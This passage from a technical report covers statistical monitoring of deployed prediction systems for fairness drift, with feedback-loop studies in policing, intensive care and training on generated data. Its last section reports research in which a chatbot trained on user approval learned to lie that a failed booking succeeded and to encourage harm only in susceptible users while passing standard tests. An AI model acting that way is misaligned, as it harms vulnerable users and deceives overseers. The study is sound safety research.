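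CUSUM can also process one case at a time. Suppose a group's false positive rate is 10% and the agency wants to detect a rise to 15%. For each honest applicant, the monitor adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 if the tool flagged that person and ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057 if it did not. The total falls by an average of 0.011 per case at the old rate and rises by an average of 0.012 at the new rate. With the alarm limit h set at 3, the average detection delay is under 250 cases, and false alarms are on average well over 1,000 cases apart. Raising the limit lengthens the delay roughly in proportion, but lengthens the time between false alarms exponentially.

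These averages assume that the agency knows the old rate exactly. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran CUSUM on gaps in error rates between groups of synthetic patients for 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the random draw of patients than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one set of patients did not transfer to another, so an agency can't simply copy one that worked elsewhere.

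ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs no fixed window length. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a calculated margin, it drops the older part and reports a change. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

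The original margin is conservative because it allows for every possible split and assumes only that the data are independent. With 500 cases in each part and a 5% setting, the averages must differ by 15 percentage points for the method to detect a change. Detecting a five-point difference would require about 5,500 cases in each part. A busy website may collect that many in a few minutes, but it could take years to collect them for one group of benefit claimants.

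### How many outcomes a monitor needs

The following calculation gives the delay for a simple test. A group's false positive rate has been 10% and rises to 15%. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The relevant cases are honest members of the group, since only they can be false positives. The number it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.10)]² ≈ 250.

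The 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate in a one-sided test, which detects only a rise, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. Among 250 honest people, the agency expects 25 flags at the old rate, and the count will reach 33 or more by chance only about 5% of the time. At the new rate, it expects 37 or 38 flags and will count at least 33 about 80% of the time.

If 100 relevant cases arrive each month, the test takes two and a half months. If the agency learns the outcomes of only a fifth of them, the test takes more than a year. In that time, the tool assesses about 1,250 honest members of the group and flags about 60 more of them than it would have at the old rate.

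| Change to detect | Known outcomes needed | At 100 a month | At 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 10% to 15% | 250 | 2.5 months | Over a year |
| Rise from 10% to 12.5% | 950 | 9.5 months | 4 years |
| Gap between two groups, at 10% and 15% | 540 in each group | 5.4 months | 2 years and 3 months |

Halving the rise almost quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Comparing two groups also requires more cases than comparing one group with a known past rate, because both groups' rates are uncertain. The numbers in the last row are per group, so the smaller group determines the delay.

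Measures that depend on rare outcomes take longer still. Roy and colleagues note that a true positive rate uses only the people who had the outcome. If 4% of applicants commit fraud, an agency would need about 6,250 applicants with known outcomes to find 250 frauds.

Small groups may never supply enough cases for a reliable test. With 50 known outcomes, the test has 80% power only if the false positive rate rises from 10% to at least about 22%. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for the range of disparities that are too small to detect at a given group size, and proposes Bayesian inference for small groups in place of the usual large-sample tests. An agency that reports no significant disparity should therefore also report the smallest disparity it could have detected, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the system is fair or the test had too few cases.

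### False alarms from repeated testing

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. If an agency tests 10 groups every month for two years, it runs 240 tests and should expect 240 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in the first month and almost 100% over the two years. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one.

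A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false alarm rate among all the tests, so each has a rate of about 0.02%. The chance of any false alarm in two years is then at most 5%, but detecting the rise from 10% to 15% requires about 740 known outcomes instead of 250.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags subgroups using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. This is less strict than limiting the chance of any false flag. With 10 groups, the analyst ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no disparity) from smallest to largest. The analyst compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%, then flags every group up to the last one that meets its limit. This controls errors across groups in one round of tests, but does not by itself control them across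 repeated monthly tests.

Repeatedly testing a dataset as it grows also raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a data stream with no drift and reran a standard test as cases arrived. They had set the false alarm rate at 10%, but soon more than 10% of runs had produced at least one false alarm.

### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

Sequential tests let an organisation check results after every case and stop once the evidence is strong enough. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the system is unfair. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to compare how a model treats two groups.

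In the welfare example, each round pairs one honest woman with one honest man. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each round, chooses a stake λ. The round multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ × (Y_woman − Y_man),

where Y is 1 if the tool flagged the person and 0 if it did not. With a stake of 0.5, six rounds could run as follows.

| Round | Woman | Man | Multiplier | Wealth |
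|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Not flagged | Not flagged | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Not flagged | Flagged | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.5 | 2.53 |

For a 5% false alarm rate, the agency raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the tool flags honest women and men at the same rate, the gambler is as likely to lose a round as to win it. The average multiplier is then 1, whatever the stake, so average wealth stays at 1. Wealth can therefore reach 20 in at most one run in 20, because it is never negative and a larger share of such runs would push the average above 1. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds for the monitor's whole life, however often anyone checks it.

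In month 12, the tool flags 28% of honest women and 9% of honest men. At these rates, a gambler with a stake of 0.5 would reach 20 after a little over 50 pairs on average. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the gambler would need more than 500 pairs even with the best fixed stake. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait.

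A fixed stake would work badly if the tool started out fair. With a rate of 9% for both groups, the gambler would typically lose about nine-tenths of their wealth in 100 rounds. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the stake after each round using only past results. The stake starts at zero and can become positive or negative, so the gambler can bet on either group being worse off. They prove that the test eventually detects a gap that opens later, if the gap then stays above some minimum. Detection is not guaranteed if the gap closes again.

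The method can also ignore gaps below a tolerance ε. The gambler splits the initial wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and in each game subtracts ε from the difference between the groups. In Chugg and colleagues' experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test almost always detected unfairness sooner than permutation tests that had the same false alarm rate and were repeated on each new batch of data.

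Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test for harmful changes in a model's error. The test calculates an upper limit for the error before release and a lower limit for the error since release, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, even if the data keep drifting. If an agency applied the test to one group's false positives, it could detect a rise that might not show in overall accuracy.

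This test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a late change. Suppose the error is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and 20% afterwards. The average passes 15% only after another 1,000 cases, and the alarm comes later still. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The guarantee is then weaker, because it covers the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance that one ever occurs.

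*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets to distinguish kinds of drift. The method ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler betting on the ranks cannot expect to win. The ordinary version of this test, called a conformal test martingale, raises an alarm after any detectable change in the errors. WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so mild covariate shift does not trigger an alarm. A second test examines only the inputs. An alarm from the main test alone probably means concept drift, while alarms from both probably mean extreme covariate shift.

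On three datasets with artificial concept drift, WATCH detected the drift after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same guarantee. A version of WATCH that only guarantees an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm took 102, 156 and 143. The theory requires the assumption that new data may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this assumption. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and their experiments are unaffected. Retraining a system on only the latest cases could violate the assumption.

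A monitor that adapts to covariate shift can miss serious harms to rights. In the first year of the welfare example, WATCH would treat the shift as benign and adapt to it, even though the false positive rate for honest women triples. The agency would need a separate test of the gap between men and women, such as the betting test.

Researchers in software verification have developed monitors that update an estimate of fairness after each decision, so staff can follow a trend before any alarm goes off. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) considers systems whose decisions change the population over time, such as a bank whose loans affect later credit scores. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extends the approach to systems whose state is partly hidden. The monitors' guarantees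 depend on assumptions about how the system evolves.

A betting test can provide evidence that a system is unfair, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the system is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test with three possible results: the fairness gap is within a legal tolerance, the gap exceeds it, or the evidence is still inconclusive when the auditor's budget runs out. Results were often inconclusive for systems with a gap close to the tolerance. The test's stopping limits are working rules with no exact guarantee on errors, so a regulator would need to check their error rates before relying on them.

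### Estimating errors with few outcomes or none

If outcomes are scarce, a second model can predict the missing ones, and the organisation can use the few real outcomes to correct for errors in the predictions. Suppose the predictions imply an error rate of 8% across 1,500 cases without outcomes. On 100 cases with outcomes, they imply 9%, but the true error rate is 14%. The implied rate is five percentage points too low on those 100 cases, so adding five points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13% for the whole population.

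*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test based on this principle. In an image task with one real outcome and 15 guesses at each step, the error passed the permitted level at step 600. The test raised an alarm at about step 760, only slightly earlier than a test that used only the real outcomes, which did so at about step 800. A test without any real outcomes raised no alarm in the period studied. The settings allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25%, which is high for a monitor that might stop a public service.

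The correction is valid if the cases with real outcomes are a random sample of current cases. With selective labels, the sample is not random, so the agency could correct the second model's predictions only for flagged applicants.

Methods that use no outcomes must assume something about the model, often that its predicted risks are still correct. In the welfare example, the agency could take the tool's 10% fraud estimate for irregular earners and conclude at month 18 that one investigation in ten finds fraud, when the true figure is one in fifty. The method would keep producing the month 12 figures as long as the mix of applicants stayed the same, because it assumes that the drift the agency needs to detect has not happened.

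Without such an assumption, the data may be consistent with very different disparities. At month 18, officials have cleared 980 men and 2,940 women whom the tool flagged. Nobody has checked the 9,000 men and 7,000 women whom it did not flag. If all the unflagged people are honest, the false positive rate is 9.8% for men and 29.6% for women. If none of them are, both rates are 100%, so there is no gap.

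A weak assumption can sometimes be enough to estimate the gap in false positive rates. If the agency is confident that at most 10% of the unchecked applicants commit fraud, the false positive rate lies between 9.8% and 10.8% for men and between 29.6% and 31.8% for women, a gap of 19 to 22 percentage points. But the same assumption barely narrows the range of possible true positive rates. The tool found 20 frauds among men, and up to 900 may have gone undetected, so it catches between 2% and 100% of the frauds among men.

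*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that if a developer measures disparity only among people with known outcomes and optimises a system for that figure, the system may hide the true disparity. The developer can use another model to fill in the missing outcomes and calculate disparity for the whole population, but this adds that model's errors to the result.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, can be measured without outcome data because it compares only decisions. An agency that recorded applicants' sex could see within the first year that the tool's flag rate for women was rising towards 30% while the rate for men stayed at 10%. This would give the agency an early reason to investigate, though it would not show whether the difference was justified.

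### When group membership is missing

Many organisations do not record ethnicity, disability or other protected characteristics, and the law may limit how they process such data. Incomplete data also lengthen the delay. If only one applicant in ten states their group, and those who do are a random sample, the test that took two and a half months takes more than two years.

People who answer an optional question are seldom a random sample of those asked. Suppose a tool flags 30% of women and 10% of men, and the agency using it asks applicants their sex. If 15% of unflagged applicants answer but only 5% of flagged ones do, perhaps because they distrust the agency, the flag rate among those who answer is 12.5% for women and 3.6% for men. The gap appears to be 9 points instead of 20, and collecting more answers in the same way will not correct it.

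An analyst can infer group membership from names, postcodes or other proxies. If there are equal numbers of women and men and the proxy is right 80% of the time for each, the group labelled as women is 80% women and 20% men, and the group labelled as men is 80% men and 20% women. If the true flag rates are 30% for women and 10% for men, the measured rates are 26% and 14%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and a test needs almost three times as many cases to detect it.

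This calculation assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If they are related, the measured gap can be too large or too small. A postcode, for example, may identify members of an ethnic minority mainly in poorer districts, where the tool also flags more people. Asking a small random sample of applicants which group they belong to would let the analyst measure the proxy's errors and correct for them.

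### When the system changes the outcomes

The tests above assume that recorded outcomes are correct, but a feedback loop can alter them. Suppose a hospital model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of complications, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients have complications. A monitor that compares this number with the predicted 40 will signal an error in a correct model.

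*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a hospital can get more false alarms if it monitors a model using only untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment did not affect. These are mostly patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. In simulations, too much trust could also delay the detection of real deterioration in the model's performance, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated and so there was less evidence about the model's predictions for them.

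An organisation monitoring a model must decide what to measure, such as how accurately the model predicts outcomes without treatment, or the results of the care patients actually receive. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, combining three criteria with two sources of data. The paper explains that the choice of criterion affects the speed of detection, the assumptions needed and how easily staff can interpret the result.

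In other cases, feedback makes a system look better than it is, a danger that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes. At month 18, the welfare agency's 4,000 investigations uncover 80 real frauds. Suppose that 5% of the 3,920 honest people investigated miss a deadline because of the strain, and that officials record these 196 cases as fraud. The records then show fraud in 6.9% of investigations, above the 3.6% of applicants who actually commit it. The tool appears to do better than a random draw, and the 196 wrongly flagged people are missing from the count of false positives.

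Random checks would reveal the problem even if they caused the same strain. Officials who investigated applicants at random would record fraud in about 8.4% of cases, of which 3.6 percentage points would be real fraud and 4.8 would be missed deadlines recorded as fraud. The tool's rate is 6.9%, which is worse than random selection. To find out how many people had actually committed fraud, the agency would need other evidence, such as an independent review of the case files.

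If an agency checks some applicants more often than others, Chugg and colleagues' test can correct for this with inverse-probability weights, but large weights can delay detection. The upper bound on the expected detection time grows roughly with the square of the largest weight. If the agency checks some applicants at only a tenth of the rate of a random sample, the bound becomes about 100 times larger. A usable monitor therefore needs a reasonable number of checks on low-risk cases from the start.

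### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An audit may be out of date before it ends, since developers often update their models. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how many samples an auditor needs in this situation. The developer gives the auditor a random sample of people with the current model's decisions, and describes the class of models from which the next version will come. The auditor estimates the current gap in statistical parity and identifies new models that would preserve it. A "weak" audit finds one such model, while a "strong" audit finds all of them.

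For a weak audit of a class with |F| possible models, Ajarra and Basu prove that a sample of the order of

(18/ε²) × log(8|F|/δ)

is enough, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 possible models, an error of five percentage points and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 86,000 people. A million possible models would raise this to about 136,000, whereas halving the permitted error would quadruple it. By comparison, an auditor can measure the gap of one fixed model to within five points with at most about 770 people in each group. The larger figures are worst-case guarantees, and an audit may succeed with far fewer people. In an experiment with 1,000 records from COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points.

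Most model classes are infinite because a parameter can take any value. For these, Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension (SP for statistical parity), which reflects how many different patterns of treatment the models can produce across two groups. Suppose a class of models can accept or reject three people in all eight possible combinations. If two of the three belong to the same group, accepting one of them instead of the other doesn't change the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. Ajarra and Basu count five patterns that differ in how they treat the groups.

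The required sample grows in proportion to the SP dimension, apart from logarithmic factors, and with the inverse square of the permitted error. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data it takes to learn a model, so an auditor may need less information to check a model's fairness than to reconstruct the model. But if the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough for either kind of audit. The sample must also be larger when one group is small. Under the formula, a sample in which one group makes up 5% must be about five times as large as one with equal groups.

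These guarantees have two limits that matter for rights. First, Ajarra and Basu measure the absolute size of the gap, so an update could reverse which group is worse off and still count as preserving the gap. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the direction of the gap for this reason. Second, the guarantees apply only to the population the auditor sampled. In the welfare example, the gap in flag rates grew to 20 points although the model did not change. An auditor who approved every update in advance would still need to monitor the population the agency applied the tool to.

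## Simulations and controlled experiments on feedback

Researchers can simulate a feedback loop by letting a prediction program's outputs change the next round of data, retraining the program on that data and repeating. They have to assume how police officers, doctors or users respond to the outputs. In a controlled experiment, they can observe those responses directly, but usually only for a short time and in one place.

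### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated the use of PredPol in Oakland. They ran a published version of its algorithm on the city's 2010 police records of drug crime. The algorithm divides a city into cells and predicts a crime rate for each. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the rate in cell n at time t as

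λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)).

Here μ_n is the cell's usual rate, and the sum covers all earlier crimes in the cell, recorded at times t_i. If μ_n is 0.1 crimes a day, θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1, a new record immediately raises the predicted rate from 0.1 to 0.15, and half of the increase wears off within a week. Police patrol the cells with the highest predicted rates. Any drug arrest they make there becomes a new record and raises the rate again.

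Recorded drug arrests were 200 times as common in West Oakland and near International Boulevard as in other parts of the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Lum and Isaac compared the records with estimates of where drug users live and simulated how PredPol's algorithm would have directed police. They found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, as the news outlet The Markup (2021) summarises. PredPol has argued that its program cannot violate civil rights in this way because it uses no data on race. The simulation undermines that argument, since the locations of past arrests were enough to produce the disparity.

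One objection is that people may buy or use drugs far from home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group adds that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates, only on police finding additional crime in the places the program selects. This is correct, but the size of the racial disparity does depend on the estimates.

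Lum and Isaac also did not have any predictions that a police force had received. The Markup later analysed real PredPol predictions, so its analysis belongs with the measurements of systems in use.

### How prediction methods and crime reports change the loop

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) describes simulations that vary the conditions of such a loop. In one, two districts had the same crime rate, but police started with 20% of patrols in one and 80% in the other. When patrols followed the recorded crime rates, the split stayed at 20 to 80, as expected from the urn model. When the agency used naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, the district that started with 80% was receiving every patrol after about 40 weeks.

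This happened even with an equal start. In ten runs, naive Bayes ended up sending all patrols to one district five times and to the other five times. Reaching that point took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

The agency's explanation is that machine learning can exaggerate small differences in its data. For example, a hypothetical program could square each district's share of recorded crime, rescale the results to add up to 100%, and assign patrols in those proportions. If the crimes those patrols discover become the next round's data, a split of 55 to 45 becomes 60 to 40, then 69 to 31, 83 to 17 and 96 to 4.

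As in the urn model, residents' reports weakened the loop when people in both districts reported crime equally often. But if one district's residents reported crime more than twice as often as the other's and the true crime rates were similar, most patrols went to the district with less crime. Without any reports, patrols could also end up where crime was easier to see instead of where it was more common.

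The agency also simulated an earthquake-style model with 25 areas that had equal crime rates, but five of them began with 50% more recorded crime than the rest. After a simulated year, the predictions for those five had risen further and those for the other areas had fallen. The historical records mattered most in this simulation, whereas the starting split was the least important factor in the simulations with two districts. A developer therefore can't assume that the same cause matters most in every system.

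The size of these effects depends on the agency's assumptions that a police visit makes detecting a crime five times as likely and that no human questions or overrules the program. The agency acknowledges that real policing is much more complex.

### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues studied arrests during a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the map came from an algorithm or a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which.

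| Division | Days (analyst / algorithm) | Arrests in boxes | Reported crimes in boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 / 62 | 33 / 61 | 221 / 714 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 82 / 70 | 34 / 57 | 485 / 1,021 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 117 / 117 | 102 / 208 | 993 / 1,937 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

The table adjusts North Hollywood's algorithm figures to 82 days. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days, but those boxes also had two to three times as much reported crime. The number of arrests across whole divisions did not change significantly.

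The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). However, there were few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, 71 of 102 arrests there on analyst days were of Black people (70%), compared with 158 of 208 on algorithm days (76%). With samples this small, a test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 15 percentage points. A test on all of Southwest's arrests could detect a difference of about 3.5 points, but only 4% to 8% of those arrests were inside the boxes, so a change there would barely affect the total.

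The trial also did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that these rose while arrests did not, but they lacked the data to rule it out. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the 2015 paper that first reported the trial's effect on crime. Several of that paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

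### Why the simulation and the trial can both be right

The two studies used different data. Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm data on drug crimes, which police mostly discover by looking for them. The Los Angeles algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so an arrest in a box did not automatically raise the box's predicted rate. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if police use such a program with data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

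Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's targets with estimated drug use, whereas the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts. The trial therefore could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared, such as sending police to the same minority neighbourhoods too often.

Its design also made a slow feedback loop hard to detect. Days in the same division were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analyst, and any records that patrols created could be used in the next day's map, whichever method produced it. An imbalance that built up over months would have affected both methods. To measure it, researchers would need to assign whole areas to one method for a long period and keep their records separate.

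The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm for a day did not greatly change who was arrested, but the simulation is also good evidence that the algorithm can reinforce a bias in arrest data. Victims' reports are a better input than drug arrests, but the EU agency's simulations illustrate how they can still skew a program's predictions if some communities distrust the police and report fewer crimes.

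### Clinical models that learn from their own mistakes

Hospitals retrain models to keep up with changes in patients and treatment. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how retraining can go wrong with a model that predicts death in intensive care. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who believe it may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's records then appear to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from them. This is the outcome loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification.

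The simulation used records of about 31,000 intensive care patients from 1996 to 2019, of whom about 10% died. The researchers set the model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20%. They then changed the recorded outcome of wrongly flagged patients to death, updated the model, reset the threshold to give a 20% rate on the available records, and repeated the process. When they tested the model on separate patients with correct outcomes, its false positive rate kept rising.

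In a simplified example, 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them. If doctors always withhold treatment from flagged patients, all 180 die and the records show 720 survivors. The developer wants the model to flag 20% of recorded survivors, so they lower the threshold until it flags another 144. Among the next 1,000 similar patients, the model will wrongly flag 180 + 144 = 324, or 36% of those who would survive with treatment.

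Suppose doctors follow only a share γ of the false alarms. If the model keeps ranking patients in the same order and the developer resets the threshold using only the latest records, each round changes the false positive rate from x to 0.2 + 0.8γx.

| Share of false alarms followed | At release | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 100% |
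| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Two hospitals that start with the same model could end up with false positive rates of 22% and 33% only because doctors at one follow it more often.

The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of accuracy, would not reflect any of the increase. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores, which does not change in this calculation. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a logistic regression model's AUC also stayed stable while its false positive rate rose.

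Without feedback, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they had frozen in 1997, but with feedback it did worse. Retraining on only the latest year's data was one of the worst methods, although earlier research without feedback had recommended it for adapting to changes at the same hospital.

The simulated doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate on the original training data rose. Their scepticism slowed the deterioration with one type of model but not with another, a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose after each update, so it looked better on the old data and the doctors trusted it more, even as it made more errors on new patients.

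*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, a later paper by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), examined what makes the problem worse. Large neural networks deteriorated more than small ones when the initial false positive rate was 20%. The threshold that performed best at release on F1, a standard score, had a false positive rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold with a rate of 9% performed better over the long run.

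Doctors' corrections also helped more than would be expected from the number of errors they removed. A model with a 20% false positive rate whose doctors correct half of its mistakes initially creates about as many false records as a model with a 10% rate and no corrections, but the corrected model deteriorated less. Raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate removes only the least confident errors, whereas the simulated doctors corrected errors of every kind, including confident ones.

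Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which staff do not see its predictions about current patients. The 2022 paper points out that such a trial cannot reveal this loop, because nobody acts on the predictions. Most of the simulations in the two papers assume that doctors follow every prediction and that every error changes an outcome, which the papers describe as a worst case.

### Later tests of the clinical simulations

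*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), shows how much smaller the effect may be in a real hospital. The researchers studied CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. For 100 consecutive alerts, they surveyed clinicians and checked records to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers then used their observations to choose values for a simulation of retraining.

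Under the conditions closest to the hospital's, about one alert in ten prevented a bad outcome. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. This loop differs from the one in the intensive care simulations because successful treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms, so the retrained model may learn to ignore real danger. Colacci and colleagues mainly measured the AUC, which the earlier simulation had shown to be a poor guide to false positives.

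One deployed model can also make another less accurate. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes how Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this that year with data on 130,000 critical care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% in specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies. The researchers also tested a model built after another was already in use, and two models in use at the same time. If doctors respond to one model's warnings and save patients, dangerous symptoms lead to death less often in a second model's data. The second model's provider may see concept drift without knowing that another company's product caused it.

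One of the two health systems in Vaid's study was Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). Both of Adam and colleagues' papers use intensive care records from the same hospital, so the results are not fully independent. No updating method worked in all of Vaid's scenarios. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) also treat updates as a source of new risks, even when changes in patients or their behaviour make an update necessary.

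### Training on generated data

AI systems now produce much of the text and many of the images that developers may collect to train later systems. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated training on earlier models' outputs, using four image datasets. In one experiment, each new classifier learned from labels that the previous one had assigned. Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10–15% on two datasets of coloured digits. On one of these datasets, the gaps between groups in positive prediction rates and in error rates both grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

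Results were less informative on FairFace, a set of photographs balanced by race and gender. Classifiers that had to identify gender started at only 57% accuracy and fell to chance within ten generations. Because they started so close to chance, their decline is weak evidence of how a good classifier would deteriorate.

In another experiment, the researchers trained each image generator on the previous generator's pictures. With CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the minority gender group's share of the generated images eventually fell to 0%. The outcome was hard to predict. Of two sets of digit images, one lost its balance between classes but largely kept its balance between groups, while the other came to consist mainly of the majority group.

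A developer who checked each classifier against the previous one's labels would have found almost 100% accuracy and no gap in error rates. The decline appeared only in comparisons with the original data. The results were most severe when Wyllie and colleagues trained each generation entirely on synthetic data. Replacing half of it with real data greatly slowed the decline, but if the classifier often rejected members of a group, the simulated group then supplied fewer successful examples to the next generation.

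Training on generated data does not always amplify a bias. Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops*, link the degree of amplification to whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. Suppose 60% of the nurses in a dataset are women. A model that picks a nurse's gender at random in the same proportion will preserve the 60%, but one that always chooses the more likely gender will describe every nurse as a woman, and a model trained on its output will have no examples of male nurses.

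*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) extends the work to language models trained repeatedly on synthetic versions of Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with occupations. Disparities between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, even while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was improving. A developer who monitors only general language ability could therefore miss this. The disparities grew most when models repeatedly trained on their own output.

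### Chatbots that learn from users' approval

A chatbot's developer can also train it on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, and a language model (in most settings also Llama-3-8B-Instruct) rated its answers as a user might. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more answers like the well-rated ones.

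The experiment had four settings. In one, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence approved of answers that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, and the chatbot received better ratings when it claimed the booking had succeeded. The third concerned advice on harmful choices, and the fourth concerned political questions. Within a few rounds of training, harmful answers became common in all four.

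At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded them, and gave each user a short description with clues to their character. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not directly call the susceptible users gullible.

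Average results can hide this kind of harm. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Average approval rises during training, so the training looks like progress. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model.

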